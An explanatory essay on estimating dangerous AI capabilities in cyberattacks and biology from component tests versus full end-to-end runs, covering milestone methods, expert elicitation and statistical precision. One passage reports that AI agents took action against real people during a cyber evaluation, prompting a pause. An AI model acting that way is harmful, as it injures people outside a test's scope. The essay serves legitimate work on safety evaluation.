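# Checking component-based predictions of dangerous AI capabilities against occasional full runs

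## Component tests, full runs and what each estimates

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could carry out a seriously harmful project or help a person do so. Much of the published work concerns attacks on computer networks and the making of biological weapons. Because such projects take many steps, evaluators can test the steps one at a time and use the scores to estimate how often the whole project would succeed. They can also let the system attempt the whole project in a safe imitation and count the successes. Step tests cost little enough to repeat on every new model, while full attempts are slow and expensive and can be hazardous. One proposal is therefore to run a few full attempts, use the results to correct the estimates built from the steps, and repeat this as models change.

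### Threat models and pathways

Any such estimate starts from a threat model, an account of who might cause a given harm and how. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI developer's safety framework, which describes threat modelling as a structured way of identifying how different actors could use advanced AI to produce specific outcomes. The pathway is the ordered set of steps that would lead to the harm under a given threat model.

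In cybersecurity the steps usually come from existing catalogues. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Cyberattack Chain, a seven-stage scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin that runs from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) draws on the 14 tactics in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, but leaves out any tactic whose failure would not make the whole attack fail.

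Modellers have to choose how finely to divide the pathway. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from the same organisation, SaferAI, describes the trade-off. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with an existing test, but they also commit the modeller to particular routes, and some real routes will be missing. If the experts estimating those steps each have a different mechanism in mind, the combined number may not describe any coherent attack.

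### A cookbook in four steps

Real pathways are long, and some of their details ought to stay out of print, so take a harmless one. Suppose the outcome of concern is a printed English cookbook, made from a box of somebody's grandmother's handwritten Hungarian recipes. The steps are:

1. transcribe the handwriting;
2. translate the text into English;
3. lay out the pages;
4. get the book printed.

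The project succeeds if a cook who has never seen the originals can make the dishes from the book.

A component battery is a set of tests, each covering one step or skill of the pathway in isolation. Here the evaluator would check the system's transcriptions against pages whose text is already known, then hand it a clean transcription to translate, then a finished translation to lay out, and so on. A full run is one attempt at the whole pathway, or at a safe stand-in for it, from start to finish, which the evaluator scores on the final outcome. (Evaluators may also record milestones, marked points of partial progress inside a full run, such as a finished translation.)

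To get from component scores to an estimate of full-run success, the evaluator needs a composition rule, which can be a formula or a judgement. The result is a component-based prediction. Rodriguez and colleagues used judgement. They took 50 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver has to break into a system to find a hidden string, and mapped them onto the stages of an attack. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50. Its success rate was 40% on challenges about avoiding detection and 6.25% on exploiting vulnerabilities. From the pattern of scores Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not yet give attackers breakthrough abilities; they did not multiply anything. (Their set was not a pure component battery, since it included some simulated networks that call for several skills together.)

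The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has run both kinds of test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which AISI notes "only test specific skills in isolation". AISI also had the model attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt.

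A composition rule that multiplies success rates only makes sense when the battery's tests correspond to the steps of the pathway. The capture-the-flag tasks don't correspond to the 32 steps, many of which are presumably much easier. It would therefore be silly to predict the 3 in 10 by raising 0.73 to the 32nd power, which gives about 1 in 24,000.

### The chain rule, and what a battery measures instead

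Write P(1) for the probability that the system passes step 1, P(2|1) for the probability that it passes step 2 given that it has passed step 1, and so on. If all four steps are necessary, then

P(full success) = P(1) · P(2|1) · P(3|1,2) · P(4|1,2,3)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds exactly, however the steps depend on one another. But a component battery usually measures P(1), P(2), P(3) and P(4), each without regard to the others. If the system scores 0.8 on every step of the cookbook, the simplest estimate for the whole task is the product, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41. This estimate is correct if passing one step doesn't change the chance of passing the next.

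Four component scores of 0.8 are compatible with any rate of full success from 0.2 to 0.8, and 0.41 is the rate if failures are independent. If a hundred recipe boxes go through all four tests and twenty fail each one, eighty pass everything when the same twenty fail every time, but only twenty do when a different twenty fail each time. Failures seem likely to cluster somewhat in practice, because a box in terrible handwriting and heavy dialect is hard both to transcribe and to translate. If every step succeeds on half the boxes, and each step succeeds independently with probability 0.6 on the other half, each step still averages 0.8 but the rate of full success is 0.56.

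In that exercise, errors in one step can't affect the next, because the evaluator supplies clean material each time. In a full run, the system has to translate its own transcription, which may contain a few misread quantities even if it was good enough to pass. Integration cost is the success lost because steps must be joined, whether through inherited errors, lost context or the need to plan. If it lowers the success rate for each of the last three steps to 0.7, full success drops to 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.27. There may also be a missing step, which the pathway requires but no component test covers. For example, old recipes often use measures that a modern cook won't recognise, and none of the tests checks whether the system converts them. If it does so only half the time, full success halves again, whatever the other scores.

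*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that shows clustering in real data. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks in a laboratory, 77 of them with AI models and the internet and 76 with the internet alone. The three core tasks modelled parts of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The table below compares the product of the three pass rates with the share of people who passed all three.

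| | Cell culture | Molecular cloning | Virus production | Product | Passed all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With AI | 69% | 16% | 18% | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| Internet only | 55% | 18% | 12% | 1.2% | 6.6% |

Part of the gap is an artefact, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. The virus rates therefore already include that step, and the product counts it twice. Leaving cell culture out of the multiplication gives 2.8% and 2.2%, still well below the observed rates. The last column is based on only four and five people respectively, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Its direction is what one would expect, since people differ in skill and persistence, and someone who manages the cloning is more likely than average to complete the other tasks. Of the statistical models Hong and colleagues compared, those that allowed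 for differences between individuals predicted held-out data best.

The trial also leaves out most of the difficulty of integration, because the organisers split the workflow into distinct tasks and participants did not join them into one project. As a measure, passing all three tasks therefore falls between a component battery and a full run.

One way to account for dependence is to estimate the conditional probabilities directly. In their cyber report, Murray and colleagues ask experts how likely an attacker, helped by an AI model with a stated benchmark score, is to succeed at each tactic given success at the previous one. They then multiply the answers. Conditioning on the previous tactic alone is exact if nobody can pass a tactic without having passed all the earlier ones; otherwise it is generally an approximation. They acknowledge other simplifications. An attacker who has found one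 way of moving through a network can reuse it, which makes later moves more likely, and the model does not allow for partial success at a tactic.

The requirement that every step be necessary matters because a capable system may find a different pathway. Zero Energy is a simulated network that AISI built with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in the title, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The two newer models got in by routes AISI had not intentionally placed. A battery of component tests built around one expected route could have underestimated their chance of success, even if its scores were accurate.

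Evaluators use the difference between predicted and observed full-run success to estimate a correction for component-based predictions. If the cookbook prediction is 41% and full runs succeed 27% of the time, an evaluator might subtract 14 percentage points from the next prediction, or multiply it by about two thirds. The correction may not suit another model, or even another checkpoint (a saved version of a model during its development). The version of Mythos Preview in the April results could not complete AISI's second simulated network, an industrial one, but in May 2026 AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had completed both networks.

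### A model acting alone and a model helping a person

When a model acts alone, its success rate is the share of full runs in which it reaches the end. AISI measures this rate on its cyber ranges, which it describes as simulated networks whose weaknesses form sequential attack chains, starting with the attacker already having network access. As of the spring 2026 tests, the ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Even full runs therefore estimate success only on the simulated networks, and applying that estimate to a defended network requires further argument.

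When a model helps a person, the quantity of interest is uplift, the gain in the person's success from having access to the model. Measuring it takes one group with access and one without, because some people would have succeeded anyway. In the laboratory trial, the uplift on all three core tasks together was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9.9 to +6.9.

Uplift depends on what the person already has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an actor's money, skills, materials and contacts as rungs of a ladder already in place, with AI supplying some of the missing ones. A Hungarian-speaking typesetter needs little help with the cookbook, while someone who knows neither Hungarian nor page layout needs a lot, so the same model can give them very different uplift.

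A component-based prediction of uplift multiplies the step success rates separately for people with and without AI, then compares the two products. If people pass each of the four cookbook steps 70% of the time unaided and 80% of the time with AI, and the steps are independent, full success rises from 24% to 41%, so a 10-point gain on each step becomes a 17-point gain overall. But if no printer will take the job, neither group can succeed, and the same gains on the first three steps produce no uplift.

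### Why full runs are rare, and three positions

Component tests are mostly short and automatic, and evaluators can rerun them on each new model. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues base their estimates on benchmarks for roughly this reason. They consider uplift studies and expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful behaviour out of a system) more comprehensive, but object that these take a lot of resources and go out of date with the model.

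Full runs vary widely in the resources they need. A simulated network is expensive to build but reusable. Each attempt can still use a lot of computing. AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and its performance was still improving at that limit. A full-run rate therefore applies only to a particular level of elicitation, the effort made through prompting, tools or compute to bring out what a model can do. Laboratory trials are slower, and the one above took a team of four more than a year. Full runs can also be dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after AI agents took action against real people during a test.

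Some developers already limit their use of the expensive tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a framework under which the developer first tests whether a model has all the capabilities a threat scenario would need, and further evaluates the scenario itself only if the model has them all.

Evaluators could estimate each model's danger from a battery of component tests and a composition rule. They could instead rely on full runs, and count only attempts at the whole pathway as evidence about it. Or they could combine the two. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a proposal to do this for biology, with benchmarks for every model and in-depth trials perhaps twice a year to check how informative the benchmarks are.

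## The case for relying on component tests

Component tests provide information that full runs lack. They can show which step of a pathway a model makes easier, and they can be used to estimate the chance of full success when it is too rare to observe. This is a stronger reason to rely on them than the fact that they are easy enough to rerun on every new model, because a test that is easy to run can still be wrong.

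### Finding the step to defend

If a model gets through a simulated network in 30% of full runs, defenders of such networks learn that they have a problem, but not where to spend money on it. Rodriguez and colleagues designed their tests to help with that decision. They used incident records and interviews with specialists to look for bottlenecks, the stages of an attack that have traditionally required the most time, effort or expertise, and then chose challenges that exercise those stages. Their main worry is that AI will sharply reduce what a bottleneck requires, since those demands have kept less capable attackers out.

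Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and found that it did much better at avoiding detection than at exploiting vulnerabilities, with malware development (30%) and reconnaissance (11%) in between. They argue that evaluators had concentrated on exploitation and neglected evasion and other ways of staying hidden. The scores are long out of date, but a defender could use the same kind of breakdown for a current model.

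The final result of a full run can even mislead evaluators about which step the model failed. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) gives an example from tests of AI agents on security tasks. (An agent is a language model with software that lets it act, for instance by running commands.) On one task, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually failed before obtaining something it needed to reuse later, but its low success rate looked like an inability to do the reuse step. An evaluator can discover this by recording which milestones the model reaches, or by testing the reuse step separately.

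### The milestone method

If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator needs 10,000 full runs on average to see a single success. In 2024 Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way round this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, set out the procedure and later put it to the test. It goes like this:

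1. Divide the task into milestones that the agent has to pass in a fixed order.
2. For each milestone, prepare a starting state in which all the earlier ones are already done. Phuong and colleagues took theirs from a solution written by a person.
3. Run the agent from that state several times and record how often it passes the next milestone.
4. Multiply the rates.

For the cookbook, the evaluator would give the system a finished transcription of one box of recipes and count how often it translated that box acceptably. This rate estimates P(2|1) rather than P(2).

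Phuong and colleagues ran ten trials per milestone. On "Implement paper", a task with four milestones, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all forty trials. The estimated chance of success is still above zero, because Phuong and colleagues used a Bayesian calculation that started by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely at each milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with 97.5% probability, the chance that one complete attempt succeeds is below 1 in 2,700. An evaluator who applied the same calculation to full runs would need about 10,000 of them, all failures, to reach that bound.

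### How much precision the method buys

Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent passes each half the time, so the true rate of full success is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. The standard error of a success rate p estimated from N full runs is √(p(1 − p)/N), or about 0.024 for 100 runs. With 100 trials at each milestone, the standard error of the product of the four estimated pass rates is about 0.0125.

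Højmark and colleagues show that this isn't special to the example. If all the milestones are necessary, N trials at each never give a larger variance than N full runs. Their proof comes down to the inequality

(1/p₁ − 1) + (1/p₂ − 1) + … + (1/pₙ − 1) ≤ 1/p − 1

where p₁ to pₙ are the milestone rates and p is their product. The left side is approximately proportional to the variance of the milestone estimate and the right side to the variance of the full-run estimate. In the example they are 4 and 15, so the variance falls by almost three quarters and the standard error by about half.

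The comparison slightly overstates the milestone method's advantage, because it compares 400 short trials with 100 long ones. If the milestones take equal work and every full run stops at its first failure, a full run involves 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875 milestone attempts on average. The work in 400 milestone trials would then be enough for about 213 full runs, which would give a standard error of about 0.017. The milestone method still has a smaller standard error, but the difference is narrower.

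Component tests have a much larger advantage when success is rare. If the agent passes each of the four milestones one time in ten, full success has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and 100 full runs will almost certainly include no successes. A hundred trials per milestone give an estimate with a standard error of roughly 0.00006. That is large relative to the true value of 0.0001, but matching that precision would take nearly 25,000 full runs.

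Engineers have long used a similar method, called subset simulation, to estimate how often a structure will fail. It breaks a rare event into a series of more probable ones, each conditional on the last. If one sample in ten survives each stage, reaching an event with odds of one in a million takes only six stages, so the number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of the rarity. *SCARCE* (2026) has since adapted the technique to rare failures of language models. Subset simulation samples each stage's starting points from the conditions that passing the previous stage produces. In the milestone method, Phuong and colleagues instead started each stage from a single prepared solution, so their rates could be off if the agent's own work looks very different.

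Step-by-step estimation seems to work best on tasks with many small, similar steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. Before paying for a million-step run, the researchers measured the error rate on a random sample of steps, giving the model the correct position each time, and used it to estimate the run's chance of success and its cost. The error rate per step stayed nearly constant as they added disks. But they knew the correct input and move at every step because they had prescribed one strategy for the whole puzzle, and few harmful projects are like that.

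### From one attempt to many

A low probability of success on one attempt may not be reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the forty failures on "Implement paper" to calculate the risk from a campaign of repeated attempts, counting every try at a milestone as one attempt. The result depends heavily on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. The failures support the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the chance of finishing stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed.

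Both figures rest on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone during a campaign than in the tests from prepared states, whatever happened earlier in the campaign. Milestone tests can't check this. Suppose one target in ten has a hidden feature that lets the agent pass every milestone, and the agent passes none on the other targets. Trials on fresh targets would show a 10% success rate at each of two milestones. Multiplying these rates predicts that the agent will complete the task 1% of the time, but it would actually do so 10% of the time. Starting the agent from a prepared state therefore removes only some of the dependence between steps.

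### Expert best-of-N

When the agent couldn't get past a milestone in a task at all, Phuong and colleagues used a fallback called expert best-of-N. At each turn, the model produces N possible next messages, and the evaluator ranks them by the probability the model assigns to each. A human expert reads down the ranking and picks the first message that seems likely to make progress, and the agent continues from there. The idea is that an agent that needs little help is close to succeeding alone.

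Phuong and colleagues measure the expert's help in bits, counting log₂(i(i + 1)) bits for choosing the message in position i. As a probability, this is a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), or 1/2 for the first message, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The weights add up to 1 over an infinite list, so they can serve as a probability distribution over positions. The estimate for the whole task is the product of the weights of the chosen messages. If the expert picks the first message, then the third, then the first again, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2 = 1/48.

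The method needs no predefined milestones and can bring out behaviour that the model would rarely show without help. But it requires an expert's attention at every step, so it loses much of the savings that make component tests attractive.

### Risk models built on expert judgement

Milestone tests still require someone to build the whole task and prepare states inside it. It takes less work to ask experts what a given score on an existing benchmark implies for each step of a pathway. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this for a single step, in which a criminal group creates and deploys malware to attack a large company. They used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag tasks whose difficulty can be measured by how long the fastest human team took.

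The experts saw five of these tasks, ranging in length from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success if that task was the hardest its AI model could reliably solve. The starting figure without AI was 25%. The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and at 40–65% with a model able to solve the whole benchmark. They disagreed widely, and Murray and colleagues had to drop the answers of two experts who had misread the question.

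SaferAI's later cyber report extends the approach to nine complete attack scenarios. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success, and the damage from a successful attack. For one ransomware scenario, each of nine experts had to estimate ten factors at five levels of difficulty, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to play five different experts. On the scenario the human experts had estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times Claude's.

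Unlike full runs, this approach can look ahead. An uplift trial can only measure existing models, but experts can say what they would expect from a model that solves tasks no current model can. Murray and colleagues also point out that some trials are practically impossible, such as a realistic trial of top-tier state hackers attacking espionage targets. The approach can no longer look ahead once models can solve the hardest task in the benchmark, because further progress doesn't change the score.

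They acknowledge that there has been little validation. No objective data connect a benchmark score with the uplift at a step, so they turned to experts. One cybersecurity specialist checked the model-generated values for implausible ones. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but hope that publishing them will let critics see precisely where they disagree.

Nuclear safety offers a precedent. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the probability of a catastrophic accident by combining the probabilities of the smaller events that could lead to one. Measuring it directly would have required melting down reactors, which was not practical. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draw inspiration from the study but doubt that its methods carry over to AI without significant adaptation, because those methods assume that analysts can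 list in advance the ways a system might fail. That works well for engineered components with known operating limits, but much less well for a general-purpose model in an open-ended setting. Their agenda, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, lists validation as an open problem.

### Ten tasks estimated both ways

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method and expert best-of-N on ten tasks that were harmless and easy enough for full runs to reveal the success rate. Most were adapted from or modelled on GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. The tasks involved running code, working through files and solving logic or arithmetic problems, and had two to eight milestones. The models were GPT-4o and, for some easier tasks, GPT-3.5-turbo. Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which each part depends on the one before, which should suit the milestone method.

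The researchers made 100 full runs of each task and 100 trials at each milestone. They started later trials from the model's own successful work on the previous milestone instead of from human-written solutions. They scored each full run in two ways. Strict scoring required the agent to submit the right answer at every milestone, in order. Outcome scoring counted only the final answer.

| Task | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Full runs, strict scoring | Full runs, outcome scoring | Expert best-of-N |
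| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent script | 0.1% (0.3%) | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Debugging program | 36.4% (45.2%) | 30% | 40% | 5.0% |
| Marathon pace | 17.6% (23.2%) | 20% | 25% | 0.0% |
| Collatz sequence | 66.6% (75.3%) | 72% | 76% | 13.8% |
| Secret Santa | 31.7% (39.8%) | 38% | 48% | 1.7% |
| Scavenger hunt | 39.2% (47.7%) | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Food sales | 76.9% (84.4%) | 73% | 95% | 5.5% |
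| Fibonacci square | 24.8% (32.8%) | 27% | 29% | 1.7% |
| Freon volume | 55.6% (64.9%) | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling | 95.2% (96.6%) | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |

The milestone method did well under strict scoring, where only the agent-script task fell outside its 97.5% interval. That miss was due to a single successful run out of 100. Under outcome scoring, seven of the ten tasks fell outside their intervals, and the milestone estimate was too low for all seven.

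Two of the seven misses are narrow. The measured rate was 25% on the marathon task, against an upper limit of 23.2%, and 76% on the Collatz task, against an upper limit of 75.3%. At these rates, a measurement from 100 runs has a standard error of about four percentage points, so chance could explain both misses. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the miss on the scavenger hunt, where the estimate was 39% and the agent reached the right answer 79% of the time.

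Scoring the same runs in two ways also shows where the error comes from. Averaged over the ten tasks, the milestone estimate is 44%, the strict rate 46% and the outcome rate 58%. Multiplying the milestone rates therefore added little error. Nearly all of the gap between the milestone estimate and the outcome rate comes from runs in which the agent got the right final answer without passing every milestone in the prescribed order.

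We should expect this from the definition, because the product estimates the probability of succeeding by the expected route, and the probability of succeeding by any route can't be smaller. Some tasks have parts that can be done in a different order. For example, a programmer with several bugs to fix can often start with any of them. In the cookbook project, a system might translate straight from the photographs of the handwriting without transcribing it, and so fail the first milestone but still deliver the book. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as tasks become more complex, because a fixed list of milestones will cover a smaller share of the possible solutions.

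Expert best-of-N did much worse. Its estimates were too low on all ten tasks and had little relation to the real rates. It gave 0.4% for the repeated-doubling task, which GPT-3.5-turbo completed 96% of the time. The estimates were low because of the method's weights, which halve the estimate when the first message is picked, even if every message the model produces would make progress. Eight such turns, one for each doubling, give 1/256, or 0.4%.

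The method resembles importance sampling, which samples from a distribution that produces the event of interest more often and then reweights the results. The correct weight is the probability of a message under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. When almost any message would do, that ratio is close to 1, but the method never uses a weight above 1/2. A different conversion from bits to probabilities wouldn't fix this. Each trivial step added to an easy task, such as printing "hello world", adds at least one bit, so with enough of these steps the easy task has as many bits as a hard one, even though the agent still completes it far more often.

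### What a defender of components can answer

Best-of-N doesn't seem fixable as an estimate of probability. A defender of the milestone method can reply that its arithmetic was correct and only the list of routes was too short, so evaluators could add the missing ones. The cyber risk models of Murray and colleagues already allow for alternatives within a step: if either of two independent techniques would be enough, with success rates of 30% and 20%, the step succeeds 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.06 = 44% of the time. But someone has to think of the techniques beforehand, and the AI models that broke into AISI's Zero Energy network found ways in that its builders hadn't intended.

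A more promising fix is to use fewer milestones and keep only those that no route can avoid. For example, an English cookbook can't reach its readers until someone has produced an English text, whether or not anyone made a transcription first. Using fewer milestones reduces precision only modestly. If the earlier example had two milestones with success rates of 25% instead of four with 50%, 100 trials at each would give a standard error of about 0.015, compared with 0.0125 for four milestones and 0.024 for full runs. For tasks that don't divide into milestones, Højmark and colleagues suggest further research on rare-event methods, such as weighted ensemble sampling.

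A defender might also point out, correctly, that nine of the ten tasks had success rates of 25% or more, where full runs work well and nobody needs milestones. But on the remaining task, the agent-script task, the milestone estimate was 0.1%, and the agent got the right final answer in 3 of 100 runs. Three successes are too few to show how large the error was, but the estimate was probably too low by a large factor, in the range where evaluators would most want to rely on the method.

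Because the estimates are too low, evaluators could treat them as a floor, which would be good evidence that a model is dangerous. To argue that a model is safe, they need a ceiling, and people are likely to read a figure like "below 1 in 2,700" as one. Even the floor is reliable only if the milestone rates are accurate for the states an agent reaches by itself, which is the transport assumption again.

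Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, and it isn't clear whether the gap would be wider or narrower. More capable models probably find more routes that evaluators didn't foresee, which would widen it. But they also pass more of the expected milestones, and when both rates approach 100%, as in the doubling task, the gap can only be small.

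## The case for relying only on full runs

Højmark and colleagues' milestone estimates were too low mainly because they included only successes by the expected route. A full run avoids this problem because it counts success by any route. The evaluator doesn't have to list the steps, check that each one is necessary or choose a composition rule. If the pathway contains something the evaluator never thought of, like the old kitchen measures in the cookbook project, the system still has to handle it to produce a good book.

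A successful full run is also hard to dispute. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, write that completing a task "conclusively establishes" that a system has the capability. Passing a component test is equally conclusive, but only about that component, so a sceptic can always name another step that the test left out. After a successful full run, the sceptic can only object that the test conditions were too easy.

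Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also explain why failed component tests can mislead. Language models can pick up skills from the material in front of them, which researchers call in-context learning. A system that narrowly fails every component test might look safe and still reach the required level partway through the project. By the time it has transcribed a hundred recipes, for example, it may have worked out how the grandmother wrote her sevens. Joining the steps can therefore help a system as well as hurt it, and only a full run includes both effects. (Barnett and Thiergart don't conclude that evaluators should switch to full runs. They think that no evaluation of this kind can show that a model is safe.)

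### What practitioners object to

Some of the strongest calls for end-to-end testing come from professional model testers. *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, from Irregular, a testing company that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, describes tests of single tasks as very useful but "insufficient to capture real world attacks", because a real operation chains many tasks together. At the time, recent models mostly scored close to the maximum on the company's task tests, but no model had solved any of its new complete attack scenarios. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduces an open set of simulated networks, also criticizes existing tests because they often "isolate individual skills from the end-to-end structure of realistic intrusions".

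David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026) that current tests cover "maybe the most bare bones fundamentals of capabilities" and are far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Armadin's AI agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and by the end of 2025 the company considered those benchmarks useless. Slater wants tests to include longer attacks on realistic systems and to record how much effort or money each attack takes.

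Irregular and Armadin both sell the kind of testing they recommend, but they are not the only source of evidence for the gap. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks in a suite of narrow tests, but completed the 32-step network in only 3 of 10 attempts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar pattern. The model solved 20 of 22 isolated challenges at least once, but averaged 59% on scenarios that require a whole attack. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because solving a challenge at least once is easier than solving it reliably.

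Slater complains that the tests are too easy and that they are isolated. Evaluators can fix the first problem without full runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that the answers had been in the training data, so it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. The new version was still a component test, and it distinguished the model from its predecessor, which did much worse.

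A harder component test still tests the component in isolation. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* gives models a fixed goal on a real phone, database or other system, with no planted weakness and no suggested route. The company watched models survey an unfamiliar system, decide where to look and combine what they found into an attack. It argues that this is "exactly what isolated single-task challenges cannot measure". This seems right to the extent that choosing the steps is part of the work, because someone who writes a separate test for each step has already made that choice for the model.

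Irregular still uses component tests. It ran its 22 isolated challenges on GPT-6 Astra alongside the scenarios. Most advocates of full runs don't go so far as to say that only full runs count.

### How much ten runs can establish

Claude Mythos Preview's first result on the 32-step network was also 3 successes in 10 attempts. Its estimated success rate is therefore 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, the probability of three or more successes in ten would be about 2.5%, and if it were 65%, the probability of three or fewer would be about the same.

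The calculation is simple when every run fails. If the true success rate is p, the probability of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.26, so ten failures rule out only rates above 26%. To rule out rates above 5%, an evaluator needs 59 failures in a row, because 0.95ⁿ first drops below 0.05 at n = 59. The table gives the same calculation for other results.

| Successes | Runs | True rates not ruled out, at 95% confidence |
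| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | up to 26% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 3 | 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 | 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 12 | 12 | 78% and above |
| 0 | 59 | up to 5% |
| 0 | 299 | up to 1% |

(The rows in which every run had the same result use one-sided limits, and the others use two-sided intervals.)

A few runs can be very informative if the model nearly always succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, in all 12 attempts, which leaves little doubt that it can usually do so. A few runs are much less informative at middling success rates. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, but two versions that each succeed half the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. A few runs are also nearly useless for showing that a success rate is low, and even a 5% rate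 may be far too high for a catastrophic attack that someone can attempt repeatedly.

Evaluators could often afford more runs on simulated networks. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that an attempt using 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, fifty-nine attempts would cost about $5,000 or $70. Newer models can cost more. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median of $168 and 15.4 hours for that model's solutions. But these sums are small compared with the five months of work AISI put into designing, building and securing the network. Laboratory trials are harder to extend, because every extra attempt needs another person and several more weeks of bench time.

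The intervals also reflect only the chance variation between repeated attempts at one target. Suppose a model always gets into 30% of company networks and never into the rest. Ten runs on a single network would either all succeed or all fail, so the measured success rate would be 100% or 0%. As evidence about networks in general, those ten runs are closer to a sample of one than a sample of ten. Irregular makes a similar point about its own challenges, where one result can depend on details of the environment or on the path the model happened to find, so it judges capability across a whole suite.

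### Errors that more runs don't remove

Treating full runs as ground truth means assuming that a model succeeds in them about as often as it would in the situation the threat model describes. It might succeed less often in full runs for several reasons.

The best-documented problem is weak elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. Other researchers then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software through which a model uses tools, and it exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when allowed several. That test covered a single skill, but full runs seem at least as exposed to the problem, since poor tools can stop the model at any step. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues for evaluating the whole system, including the tools and the degree of autonomy, because testing a model by itself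 understates the risk.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes how quickly a low result can go out of date. In a RAND study, both novices and fairly technical people using 2025 chatbots failed to solve some of the capture-the-flag challenges. When the researchers later gave those challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts and minimal human oversight. Both the model and the tools were different in the later attempt, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

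The result of a full run also depends on its token budget. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached its token limit, and AISI notes that recent models benefit most from larger budgets. An attacker with more money or patience could therefore get results that the evaluators didn't see.

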